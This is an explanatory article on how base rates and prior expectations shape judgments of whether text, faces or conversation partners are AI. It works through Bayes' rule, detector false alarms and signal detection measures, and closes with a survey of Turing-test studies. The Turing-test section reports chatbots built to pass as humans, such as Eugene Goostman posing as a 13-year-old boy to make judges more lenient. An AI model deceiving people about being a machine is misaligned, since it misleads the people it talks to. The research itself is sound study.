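# Base rates and prior expectations in judging whether something was made by AI

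## What a judge already believes before looking

People often have to judge whether a text, face or video was made by AI, or whether a chat partner is an AI, and language models do the same when asked. The verdict depends on both the evidence in the item and how likely the judge, whether a person or a model, thought AI was before examining that evidence.

Readers can start from very different beliefs about the same polished paragraph, depending on where they find it. In a private letter from the 1990s, it shows at most that the writer took care, because no program of that decade could have written it. In a classroom in 2026, it may start an inquiry. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a biology essay whose paragraphs are perhaps a little too orderly, and an instructor whose detection software returns the figure "98% AI-generated". A volunteer in an experiment announced as "human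 or AI?" has reason to doubt the paragraph before reading it, since the announcement implies that a machine produced some of the material.

### The actual share, the announced share and the believed share

The **base rate**, or prevalence, is the actual share of items or partners in a given setting that are AI. A researcher, teacher or platform may also tell judges something about that share, which may be true, false or vague. The **prior expectation** is how probable a judge thinks AI is before examining the item, whether or not this matches the base rate or what the judge was told. Studies often conflate these quantities.

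Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, varied the actual and announced shares of fabrications separately. In one experiment, half of the political speeches were fabricated, and the researchers told participants so. In another, the share was 60% and participants did not know it. In a third, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a share of 20% or 80%, again without announcing it, and the difference barely affected how well people told real speeches from fabricated ones. This is what one would expect if an undisclosed share can influence judges only through the items themselves. Participants who are told no figure still arrive with some belief about how common deepfakes are, which is distinct from both the actual and the announced share.

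When the judge is a language model, a researcher can tell it any share of AI texts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a human or an AI had written various German texts, and told them in an added sentence that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were by AI. Regardless of the stated figure, AI had written half of the textbook summaries and about 80% of the chat messages.

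A base rate also depends on what counts as AI-made. One of Schnell's hypothetical writers asks a model only to correct the grammar; another accepts a model's outline but writes every sentence. Whether to count these essays is a policy decision, and it changes the base rate. The rate also varies between populations. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) puts the share of crawlable web pages with AI-generated text, including AI-edited text, at about one in four in August 2026, but an instructor cannot assume the same rate for homework.

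Beliefs about these shares can be well off the mark. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants guessed on average that 42.4% of people in the United States used chatbots to write or edit messages, which was an underestimate, and they thought their own friends, relatives and close colleagues substantially less likely to do so. (A share of users is not a share of messages, either: someone who asks a chatbot for help once a month sends mostly unaided ones.)

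Telling judges that AI content is present doesn't give them all the same expectation either. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) told participants that an AI system had generated some of the self-presentations on an online platform. Half of them were AI-generated, and participants marked 53.8% as likely or definitely human. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants judged whether pictures were real or fake. They began by calling 63% of images fake, though this lean shrank after a few images. Participants in both studies answered after looking, so these percentages reflect what they thought AI output looks like as well as their prior expectations.

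### Bayes' rule and 10,000 essays

Bayes' rule states how a prior expectation and a piece of evidence ought to combine. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

or, writing *e* for the evidence,

P(AI | *e*) / P(human | *e*) = [P(*e* | AI) / P(*e* | human)] × [P(AI) / P(human)]

The likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor, is how often a piece of evidence appears when the source is AI divided by how often it appears when the source is human. It measures the strength of the evidence, but strong evidence can still leave a conclusion improbable. In a medical example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a condition affects one person in 15,000, and a certain eye feature occurs in 70% of people with the condition and 7% of people without it. The likelihood ratio is 10, so finding the feature raises the odds of the condition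 tenfold, to roughly 1 in 1,500.

Suppose AI is four times as likely as a human writer to produce a paragraph like the polished one above. For the 1990s letter, the prior odds of AI are zero and remain zero. An instructor who expects one essay in five to be AI starts at odds of 1 to 4 and ends at even odds. The volunteer, if she expects half the items to be AI, starts at even odds and ends at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Each judge reasons correctly from the same evidence, but their conclusions range from certainty that a human wrote the paragraph to a strong suspicion of AI. In practice, the factor of four would vary across these settings because, as Schnell points out, human prose has no single distribution. Polish is less surprising from a novelist than from a schoolchild taking an exam, for example.

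The rule also shows how much evidence a judge should demand. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should answer "AI" when the posterior odds of AI exceed 1, that is, when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against AI. That threshold is 1 if half the items are AI and 99 if one in a hundred is. A judge's readiness to say "AI" (the criterion) should therefore vary with the prior expectation, even if the judge's ability to tell AI from human (discrimination, or d') stays the same.

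Schnell illustrates this with an imaginary detector that flags 95% of AI essays (its hit rate) and 5% of human ones (its false alarm rate). A flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 95 of the 590 flags are right. Schnell repeats the count for a population that is half AI, and the middle row below applies the same arithmetic to one that is 10% AI.

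| Share of essays that are AI | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | about 16% |
| 10% | 950 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | about 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% |

The last column is the **positive predictive value**, the share of flagged items that really are AI. The detector is the same in every row and always classifies 95% of essays correctly, so an instructor can't tell from its accuracy alone how likely a flagged essay is to be AI. When none of the essays are AI, the positive predictive value is zero because every flag is a false alarm. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used such a case to measure the false alarm rates of two commercial detectors directly, by running them on essays that applicants had submitted before the release of ChatGPT.

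The 98% on the instructor's screen may not be a probability. Schnell lists other possibilities, including an estimated fraction of AI-like sentences. But suppose it is a probability, and the developer calibrated it on a collection that was half AI-written. Because the prior odds in that collection were even, a score of 98% implies a likelihood ratio of 98 to 2, or 49. In a class where 1% of essays are AI-written, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the same ratio gives posterior odds of 49 to 99, or a probability of about 33%.

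People are bad at this sort of reasoning. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) discusses a well-known question about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is wrongly positive for 5% of healthy people. If the test catches every real case, a positive result means about a 2% chance of disease. People often answer as though the disease's rarity did not matter, a fallacy that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky identified.

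Language models that are told what share of texts are AI-written can use that information far too little or far too much. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, so an ideal judge who believed the statement would multiply the posterior odds for every text by 16. Laubrock measured the shift on a logarithmic scale, where the benchmark is ln 16, or 2.77. Six base models, trained only to predict text, shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. After further training as assistants, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the benchmark. Part of the excess arose because the assistant models gave more extreme odds in general, and its size varied with the wording of the sentence that stated the share.

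### How probable AI is, and what AI would look like

A judge also needs a belief about what AI output looks like, called **expected machine style**, which is separate from how likely the judge thinks AI use is. In the formula, the prior expectation supplies P(AI), and expected machine style supplies P(*e* | AI). Two instructors may agree that a fifth of the class uses AI but accuse different students, because one treats dashes as a sign of AI and the other looks for flawless spelling.

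People disagree about which features suggest AI. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers from students in Vermont with the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for tagging pages as AI-generated. The students took neutrality and a "refusal to commit to an opinion" as signs of AI, while the editors cited enthusiasm and promotional language. Some students cited grammatical mistakes, and others cited their absence. Three editors placed about 70% of the Wikipedia tags, so the thousands of tags represent fewer people than their number suggests. The paper's explanation is still persuasive: readers suspect whatever doesn't fit the context, which is detachment among friends and enthusiasm in an encyclopedia. This involves the denominator of the likelihood ratio (how likely a human is to write the passage) as much as the numerator (how likely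 an AI is to write it), since a reader who calls a passage un-encyclopedic is judging how rarely a proper human editor would write it.

A wrong prior expectation and a wrong expected style produce different errors. A judge who overestimates how common AI is will be readier to say "AI" about everything, but will still find the AI items more suspicious than the human ones. A judge with a mistaken idea of machine style may find the human items more suspicious. Laubrock found that several models gave human texts higher AI scores than AI texts. On the chat messages, most of the assistant models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages in that collection used more verbs.

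Information can correct one belief without changing the other. In Laubrock's tests, the stated share of AI texts mainly affected the models' readiness to answer "AI". It had smaller effects, in no consistent direction, on their ability to tell the texts apart. Sixteen labelled examples, half of them human, improved that ability in 8 of 11 model conditions on the chat messages. People show a similar separation. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts trained on 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, a mixture that could easily have taught them to call everything AI. Their discrimination improved clearly (d' rose by 0.36), while their readiness to say "AI" rose by a small, statistically non-significant amount. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, found that tips on technique improved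 deepfake detection, but a warning, whether alone or combined with tips, did not have the same effect.

The two beliefs are harder to separate outside the laboratory. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, found suspicion of AI authorship in 35.1% of critical Amazon reviews of books about generative AI, and in under 6% of those in every other category. Readers may expect authors in that field to use AI, or the subject may prompt them to suspect it when a book disappoints them. The category may also contain more AI-written books, in which case the extra suspicion is warranted.

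### Where the judgments come from

The best-known setting for such judgments is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen respondents and tries to tell the machine from the human. The interrogator knows that a machine may be present and can base each question on the last answer, whereas the reader of a finished essay must work with whatever evidence it contains.

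Some studies of conversation keep this arrangement and others loosen it. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for example, participants could classify a partner as AI, human or "not sure". In single-item studies, like those of the self-presentations and the photographs, judges assess one text or picture at a time, and their guess about the overall share of AI items can affect the verdict most. It has less influence in paired studies. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw two documents, one by a writer who had been warned about AI detection and one by a writer who had not, and picked the human-written one. The question presupposes that exactly one document is human-written, whether or not the writers used AI.

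In a concealed encounter, people aren't told until afterwards that AI might be involved. In the unwarned part of *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people who watched one deepfake among four authentic videos were no more likely to notice something out of the ordinary than people who watched only authentic ones. Their prior expectation of a fake may have been close to zero, or they may have had no expectation at all because the question never occurred to them.

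## Ability to tell AI from human, and readiness to say "AI"

Suppose a volunteer in an experiment calls 70% of the AI texts "AI". That figure alone doesn't show whether she can recognize AI text or just says "AI" often. If she also calls 70% of the human texts "AI", she cannot tell the two apart. Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, uses both figures to measure separately how well a judge distinguishes two kinds of item and how readily the judge gives one of the answers.

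### Hits, false alarms and the two measures

The "signal" here is AI. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI items that the judge calls AI, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of human items that the judge calls AI. An AI's pass rate is therefore 1 − H.

According to the theory, each item gives the judge some amount of evidence for AI, and the judge answers "AI" when that amount exceeds a cut-off. In the standard version, the amounts of evidence follow two bell-shaped (normal) curves of equal spread, one for human items and one, further to the right, for AI items. **Discrimination**, or d', is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The **criterion**, c, is how far the cut-off lies to the right of the midpoint between the centres. It is positive when the judge leans towards "human" and negative when the judge leans towards "AI".

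Nobody can observe the evidence inside a judge's head, but H and F are enough to work out both measures:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c. The same lean can therefore be positive in one paper and negative in another.

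In a test described in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised 42.07% of AI images and 77.54% of real ones. The hit rate H is therefore 0.4207 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.2246, with z-values of −0.20 and −0.76. These give a d' of 0.56 and a c of 0.48, so people discriminated weakly and leaned towards answering "real". After learning from a few examples, they recognised 55.86% of the AI images and 81.92% of the real ones, which raised d' to 1.06 but lowered c only to 0.38.

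Most of those participants said they answer "AI" when they can't decide, including 70% of those who had judged everyday scenes and 89% of those who had judged more sensitive subjects. This is compatible with a lean towards "real" in their verdicts, because the question covered only the images that left a person undecided, and many of the AI images may have raised no doubt. A researcher who wants to know people's criterion therefore has to calculate it from their verdicts.

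In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) had 785 people rate how likely online posts were to be AI-generated. Discrimination (d') ranged from 0.87 for text-only social media posts to 2.83 for those that combined text and pictures, and participants generally leaned towards "human". A judge with the average d' of 1.64 and no lean towards either answer would classify about 79% of items correctly, so the paper understates this average when it describes it as slightly better than guessing.

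The formulas fail when a judge makes no errors of one kind, because z(1) is infinite. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, which tested 19 models on 198 portraits. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 recognised all 132 AI portraits but also called 15 of the 66 real photographs AI. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of "AI" answers and 1 to each total. H becomes 132.5/133 and F becomes 15.5/67, so d' is 3.41 and c is −0.97. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* applies the same correction to judgments of chat partners. It leaves out "not sure" answers, which is reasonable, but the resulting d' describes only the cases in which people answered "AI" or "human".

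### The best cut-off, and what it does to the pass rate

A judge who wants to make as few errors as possible says "AI" when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against AI, and the two curves turn that rule into a cut-off. Put the centre of the human curve at −d'/2 and the centre of the AI curve at +d'/2, and give both a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio for an amount of evidence *x* is the height of the AI curve at *x* divided by the height of the human curve:

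exp[−(*x* − d'/2)²/2] / exp[−(*x* + d'/2)²/2] = exp(d'*x*)

The squared terms cancel, which leaves this simple form. If *p* is the prior probability of AI, the prior odds against it are (1 − *p*)/*p*. Taking logarithms, the judge should say "AI" when

*x* > ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / d'

The midpoint between the curves is at zero, so the right-hand side is also the best value of c. The best value is zero when *p* is one half, positive when the judge thinks AI is less likely than not, and negative when the judge thinks AI is more likely than not.

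Now take a judge whose d' is 1 and vary only the prior expectation.

| Prior probability of AI | Best cut-off | AI items taken for human | Human items taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.20 | 95.5% | 99.65% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 0.9 | −2.20 | 0.35% | 4.5% |

The same AI passes about 31% of the time with a judge who thinks AI and human equally likely, 95.5% of the time with one who expects few AIs, and almost never with one who expects AI nearly everywhere. The AI and the judge's ability to tell it from a human are the same in every row. The judge in the last row catches nearly every AI, but also accepts real humans as human only 4.5% of the time.

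These percentages depend on what the judge expects, and how often the judge is right also depends on the base rate. Suppose a study uses equal numbers of AI and human items but doesn't tell its judges, who expect one item in ten to be AI. They will correctly classify 4.5% of the AI items and 99.65% of the human ones, for an average of 52%. A researcher who looked only at that average might conclude that the AI was almost indistinguishable from a person. Judges with the same d' who knew the proportion would average 69%.

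Expectations matter less when the evidence is stronger, because the cut-off is divided by d'. With a d' of 3, the AI would pass 22% of the time with the judge who expects 10% AI and 1.3% of the time with the judge who expects 90%. As d' approaches zero, the best cut-off moves towards infinity and every verdict comes to depend on the prior expectation alone.

The cut-off also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The general formula in Locke and Robinson (2021), *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, multiplies the prior odds by a ratio of payoffs. An instructor who expects half of a pile of essays to be AI, but regards a false accusation as nine times as bad as a missed case, should use the same cut-off as someone who expects 10% AI and minds both errors equally. A researcher who sees only her verdicts could not tell whether she was being cautious or believed that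 AI essays are rare.

People also tend to shift their criterion (c) less than they should. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which recognising a high tone earned four times as much as recognising a low one. For a listener with a d' of 3.5, close to the participants' average, the ideal criterion was −0.4. The control group averaged −0.13, and a group with symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05. If judges of AI behave similarly, a large difference in what they expect may produce only a small shift in c.

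Both reasons make it risky to infer a belief from a criterion. Solving the formula for *p* suggests that claude-fable-5, with a c of −0.97 and a d' of 3.41, judged as if about 96% of the portraits were AI. Nothing in the test implied such a share, and two of the four labelled examples that preceded the portraits were real. The model may have treated some ordinary feature of photographs as a sign of AI, or it may answer "AI" readily for reasons unrelated to probability.

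### Raw accuracy, and choosing between two items

When a test contains unequal numbers of AI and human items, a model that leans toward the more common answer scores higher on raw accuracy than an equally discriminating model that leans the other way. Two of the weaker models in the portrait test had nearly the same discrimination (d') but opposite leans. Anthropic's claude-opus-4.8 (d' of about 1.27) recognised 96.2% of the AI portraits but only 31.8% of the real photographs. Meta's llama-4-maverick (d' of about 1.11) recognised only 18.2% of the AI portraits but 98.5% of the real photographs.

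Two thirds of the 198 portraits were AI-generated. The first model classified 148 correctly (75%) and the second classified 89 correctly (45%). Had two thirds of the portraits been real, the same hit and false alarm rates would have produced scores of about 53% and 72%, reversing the models' ranking. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using balanced accuracy, which gives real and AI images equal weight. The models scored 64.0% and 58.3% on that measure.

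Balanced accuracy still falls when a judge leans towards either answer. The model claude-fable-5 had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, almost the same as the average of 88.5% for people in their twenties, although its d' was 3.41 and theirs was about 2.4. With no lean, it would have scored roughly 96% at that d'. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol had a slightly lower d' of 3.13 but scored 92.8% because its lean was milder (0.44, towards "real").

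Another way to keep a lean out of the score is to show the judge one AI item and one human item together and ask which is which. A general suspicion of AI makes both items look more suspect by the same amount, so it drops out of the comparison. The judge's belief about how common AI is drops out as well, since exactly one of the two is AI. What remains is the difference between two amounts of evidence. Its average is d', and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two items add up. The judge is right when the difference favours the true AI item, so

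proportion correct = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. For a d' of 1 the result is 76%, compared with 69% for an unbiased judge who sees one item at a time. The gain comes from the second item and requires no extra skill.

Stanislaw and Todorov say this formula requires that the judge not favour either alternative in advance. A judge with no preference between "AI" and "human" may still prefer whichever item comes first. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people and models pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one written by a person and one by an OpenAI model. As a judge, GPT-4 had a marked tendency to choose the first answer, especially when asked which answer came from the AI (c = −0.72, where a negative value means a lean towards the first position). Human judges of the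 same pairs showed no such preference. Studies usually vary the order of the items, as this one did, so that a preference for one position doesn't favour either source, though the preference can still add errors.

### Discrimination below zero

Sometimes d' is negative, which means that the judge calls human items AI more often than AI items. A lean toward either answer cannot cause this, because moving the cut-off raises or lowers H and F together, and H stays above F as long as the AI curve lies to the right of the human curve. F exceeds H only if the human curve lies to the right, which means that human items have more of what the judge takes for evidence of AI.

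A negative d' can have less interesting explanations, which need to be excluded first. Stanislaw and Todorov mention sampling error, which can produce a negative value in a small study, and judges who mix up the response keys. The argument also assumes that the two curves have the same spread. If AI writing were more uniform, its evidence might centre on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while human evidence centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The usual formula would then give a d' of 1.5 with a cut-off at 0.5, a d' of 0.5 with a cut-off at 1.5, and a negative d' with a cut-off above 2. A judge who is extremely reluctant to say "AI" could therefore appear to have the curves the wrong way round. Comparing items in pairs, or collecting graded ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, guards against this error.

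Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested people on single faces and on pairs, using synthetic faces from StyleGAN3, an older image generator. When untrained people of ordinary ability saw one face at a time, they recognised only about 30% of the synthetic ones, and their d' was about −0.5. They were below chance with pairs too, which a reluctance to say "fake" could not explain. One explanation, which the paper takes from earlier research, is that such generators produce unusually average faces, which look familiar and therefore real. These participants evidently expected fakes to look stranger than they did. A separate group scored above chance after about five minutes of training on flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, with feedback on ten practice faces.

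That result applies to one generation of AI images. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, 1,667 adults classified 85% of portraits correctly. The real photographs came from the same public collection that Gray and colleagues had used, but the AI portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Because these generators were newer and the participants had four practice trials with feedback, the improvement doesn't show that people in general have learned what to look for.

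Laubrock measured language models' discrimination without using their final verdicts, which in many conditions were the same for nearly every text. He took how strongly a model preferred "AI" to "human" for each text and counted how often an AI text scored higher than a human one. Solving the forced-choice formula for d' converts this proportion into a value that doesn't depend on any cut-off. After its training as an assistant, Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper articles, meaning that the AI text received the higher AI score in only about 24% of pairs. The simplest explanation is that the model had a mistaken idea of how AI writes, but a mistake that examples can correct is probably not the whole explanation. Labelled examples helped most models but did not remove the gap between the assistants and the base models they were made from.

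GPT-4's judgments in Zhao and colleagues' study call for more caution, because they depended on how the question was put. GPT-4 had a d' of 0.79 when asked which of two answers was by an AI, but −1.11 when asked which was by a human. Its own answers were longer than the human ones, and it seems to have tended to pick the longer answer whichever question it was asked. A fixed but mistaken idea of machine style is a less likely explanation, since that would have lowered both scores. A researcher who had asked only one of the two questions would have misread the result.

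### The highest accuracy that any judge can reach

Discrimination belongs to a particular judge looking at particular items. A separate matter is how well the best conceivable judge could do with the same evidence. Schnell gives the standard answer for the case in which AI and human sources are equally likely. Let P_A(*x*) be the probability that an AI produces a text *x*, and P_H(*x*) the probability that a human does. The total variation distance between the two sources adds up the differences over all possible texts and halves the result:

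TV = ½ Σ |P_A(*x*) − P_H(*x*)|

It is 0 if the sources behave identically and 1 if no text could come from both. The best judge chooses whichever source is more likely to have produced the text, and is right with probability

½(1 + TV)

No detector can do better with the same text, however much computing power it uses, because a text that either a human or an AI could have written doesn't contain the information needed to establish which one wrote it.

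If the base rate of AI is *p*, the best judge compares *p*P_A(*x*) with (1 − *p*)P_H(*x*) and chooses the source with the larger value. The limit becomes

Σ max{*p*P_A(*x*), (1 − *p*)P_H(*x*)} = ½[1 + Σ |*p*P_A(*x*) − (1 − *p*)P_H(*x*)|]

which reduces to the simpler expression when *p* is one half. It can never be lower than the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, since a judge can always give the commoner answer every time.

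Suppose 30% of human chat messages and 10% of AI ones contain a typing error, and a judge has no other evidence. The total variation distance is 0.2. If half the messages are AI, the best judge calls the clean ones AI and the rest human, and is right 60% of the time. If only a tenth are AI, even a clean message has odds of 7 to 1 in favour of a human author. The best judge then says "human" every time, so it is right 90% of the time but never catches an AI, even though typing errors are as informative as before.

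Similarly, the two normal curves with a d' of 1 have a total variation distance of 0.38, so accuracy can be at most 69% when half the items are AI. When a tenth are AI, the limit is 90.1%, barely above the 90% that a judge would get by always answering "human". A judge can therefore be highly accurate where AI is rare and still detect almost none of it. Reaching the limit also requires the right prior. The judge in the earlier example, who expected 10% AI in a study where half the items were AI, scored 52% when 69% was possible.

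### Whether expectations change only the criterion

The calculations above assume that the prior expectation moves the cut-off but not the curves. In experiments, this holds approximately. In Laubrock's tests of stated shares, going from 20% to 80% changed c by 1.19 on average and d' by only 0.14, though in 28 of 72 comparisons d' changed by more than chance would readily explain.

Much of the evidence on people comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of baggage. Observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which making targets rarer raised the share missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. Earlier research attributes this mainly to a higher criterion, meaning that observers need more evidence before they report a target, with little change in sensitivity,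 their ability to tell targets from other items. The effect often depends on feedback, which lets observers learn how rare the targets are. When people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect, and they start putting doubtful cases in the rare category. Readers who suspect AI online seldom find out whether they were right, so rarity alone may not make them cautious about saying "AI".

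Expectations may also affect how hard people look. One explanation for misses in visual search is that people who rarely find a target stop sooner and inspect fewer items. But this cannot explain all the misses. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people monitoring a continuously changing display, where there was no separate search to abandon, and concluded that something other than early quitting was responsible. Effort could still matter for AI text. Someone who isn't thinking about AI reads a letter for its news and may never notice the features that would have shown a machine wrote it. Changing how much evidence that reader needs before saying "AI" would not make up for the evidence they missed.

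Some direct evidence shows that expectation redirects attention. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment by Bozkir and colleagues that led some participants to expect synthetic faces. This expectation affected how often their eyes settled on a point and how far they jumped between points, and it did so more consistently than whether the face was actually synthetic. It also improved some of their classifications. A change in where people look can alter d', but the improvement in some classifications might equally reflect a new criterion.

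Zhao and colleagues' test is cleaner because each pair contained one AI answer and one human answer, so a lean towards "AI" or "human" could not affect the choice. Picking the AI answer also identifies the human one, yet people did better when asked to find the AI. With answers by GPT-5, their d' was 0.77 when they had to find the AI and 0.27 when they had to find the human. The texts contained the same information in both cases, so the wording of the question must have changed how people used it. A prior expectation could plausibly do the same, by leading a reader to look for signs of a machine or of a person.

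In conversation, the judge also helps to create the evidence. An interrogator who assumes the partner is human may chat about the weekend, a topic on which people and machines give much the same replies. One who suspects a machine can ask questions that people and machines are likely to answer differently, and follow up on an odd reply. Schnell expresses this by letting the probabilities of human and AI transcripts depend on the interrogator's strategy for choosing questions. The total variation distance and the highest accuracy anyone could reach from the transcript then depend on that strategy too. Two interrogators with different expectations may therefore differ in both d' and c. A study can separate the two effects only if it records how often interrogators took human partners for machines, as well as how often the machine passed.

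## Turing tests in which the judge knows a machine may be present

Interrogators in a Turing test know that they may be talking to a machine, but researchers have differed in what else they tell interrogators. Some know that exactly one of their two partners is a machine. Others know only that their single partner could be a human or a machine, and have to guess how likely each is.

### Turing's two versions

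Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman answer written questions from another room, and an interrogator must decide which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Both games have exactly one player of each kind, so the interrogator doesn't have to estimate how common each kind is.

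Turing was not entirely clear about whether the interrogator should know that a machine is playing. In some passages the machine seems to be pretending to be a woman, so the interrogator may think the only question is which player is the man. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, point out that this arrangement would hide the possibility that a machine is playing, so interrogators might ask less searching questions. Most later researchers have preferred a version in which the machine pretends to be a person and the interrogator knows that a machine may be playing.

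Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the partners correctly after five minutes. For someone comparing two partners, 70% correct corresponds to a d' of 0.74, so his forecast allowed for some ability to tell the machine from the human. Some people later treated the corresponding 30% error rate as a pass mark, although it isn't clear that Turing meant it as one.

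In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC discussion broadcast that January, Turing replaced the test's single interrogator with a jury that questions one partner at a time. Since the jury no longer has to choose between two partners, it could give the same answer about every one. Turing had each jury judge "quite a number of times", and specified that "sometimes they really are dealing with a man and not a machine". Including men guards against juries ignoring the replies, because a jury that met only machines could answer "machine" every time and always be right.

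How well the precaution works depends on the proportion of men, which Turing did not specify. If men are rare, a jury can still be right most of the time by always answering "machine". An organiser can detect this by reporting the verdicts on the men separately, since they would all be "machine".

### Contests, and people taken for machines

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, set chatbots against hidden people. Its conversations ranged from 5 to 25 minutes over the years, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026). The organisers offered a silver medal and $25,000 for fooling half the judges in a three-party test, and a gold medal and $100,000 for passing a version that required a robot body. No program won either medal, and the best entrant each year took a bronze.

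Judges can also mistake a real person for a machine. Researchers call this the **confederate effect**, because the hidden people in such contests are known as confederates. It is a false alarm in signal detection terms. If organizers count only the judges a program fooled and leave out these false alarms, nobody can tell whether the program was convincing or the judges were too ready to say "human".

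A program can also gain by changing what judges expect of a person. At an event for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death, the organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test, based on the 30% figure. Its developers had modelled it on a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that this made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. Under Bayes' rule, an odd reply is weaker evidence of a machine if a boy of that age might well have written it. The judges could therefore have had the right prior expectation and still have judged the program leniently.

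Some judges reach no firm view. Warwick and Shah studied conversations from tests with 30 judges at the Royal Society, and focused on those after which a judge could not say for certain which partner was the machine. When a test requires a choice, unsure judges have to guess. The 2026 study of socially fluent AI avoided this by offering a "not sure" option.

About 1.5 million people took this kind of test in the online game "Human or Not?" (2023). Each player chatted for two minutes with a person or a chatbot, then said which it was. According to Jones and Bergen, players were right about 73% of their human partners and 60% of the chatbots. The hit rate is therefore 0.60 and the false alarm rate 0.27, which gives a d' of 0.87, a moderate ability to tell people from chatbots, and a c of 0.18, a slight lean towards "human". Overall accuracy was 68%, which is closer to the figure for people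 than to the one for chatbots, so more than half of the partners must have been human and the lean helped players.

Some of the 27% of people who failed to convince their partners that they were human were not trying to. Temtsin and colleagues note that players in a human pair were judging each other, and a player could imitate a chatbot to mislead the other. Jones and Bergen found similar "trolling" in their own public test. Such games therefore exaggerate how readily judges mistake ordinary human conversation for a machine's.

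### One partner at a time

Jones and Bergen ran their 2023 test on a public website, where an interrogator talked to one partner, the "witness", for up to five minutes. Interrogators knew that the witness could be a human or an AI, and the site revealed which it was after each game. They were not told what proportion of witnesses were AIs, which depended on who else was online. When nobody else was online, an interrogator met only AIs.

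Feedback from users suggested that runs of AI witnesses led them to assume the next witness would also be an AI. Jones and Bergen therefore removed 2,104 games in which the interrogator's last three witnesses had all been AIs. This could reduce the problem but not eliminate it, since the witness was an AI in 83% of the remaining 4,730 games. One category of reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts was "No humans online", which is purely a prior expectation because it has nothing to do with what the witness wrote.

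OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of 855 games with the most successful prompt Jones and Bergen tried. Human witnesses passed in 66% of their games. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22%, partly because some interrogators thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI. These interrogators knew that many witnesses might be machines, but ELIZA did not fit their idea of what a machine would write.

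Players became more accurate as they played more games. In games against one of the less successful GPT-4 witnesses, 43% of first-time players took it for a human, compared with 31% of players overall. The pattern was reversed for ELIZA, which 15% of first-time players and 22% of players overall took for a human. Players who had learned how modern language models write may have become better at spotting GPT-4 but less suspicious of a program that wrote very differently. This is only a possibility, because there were just 39 first games against ELIZA.

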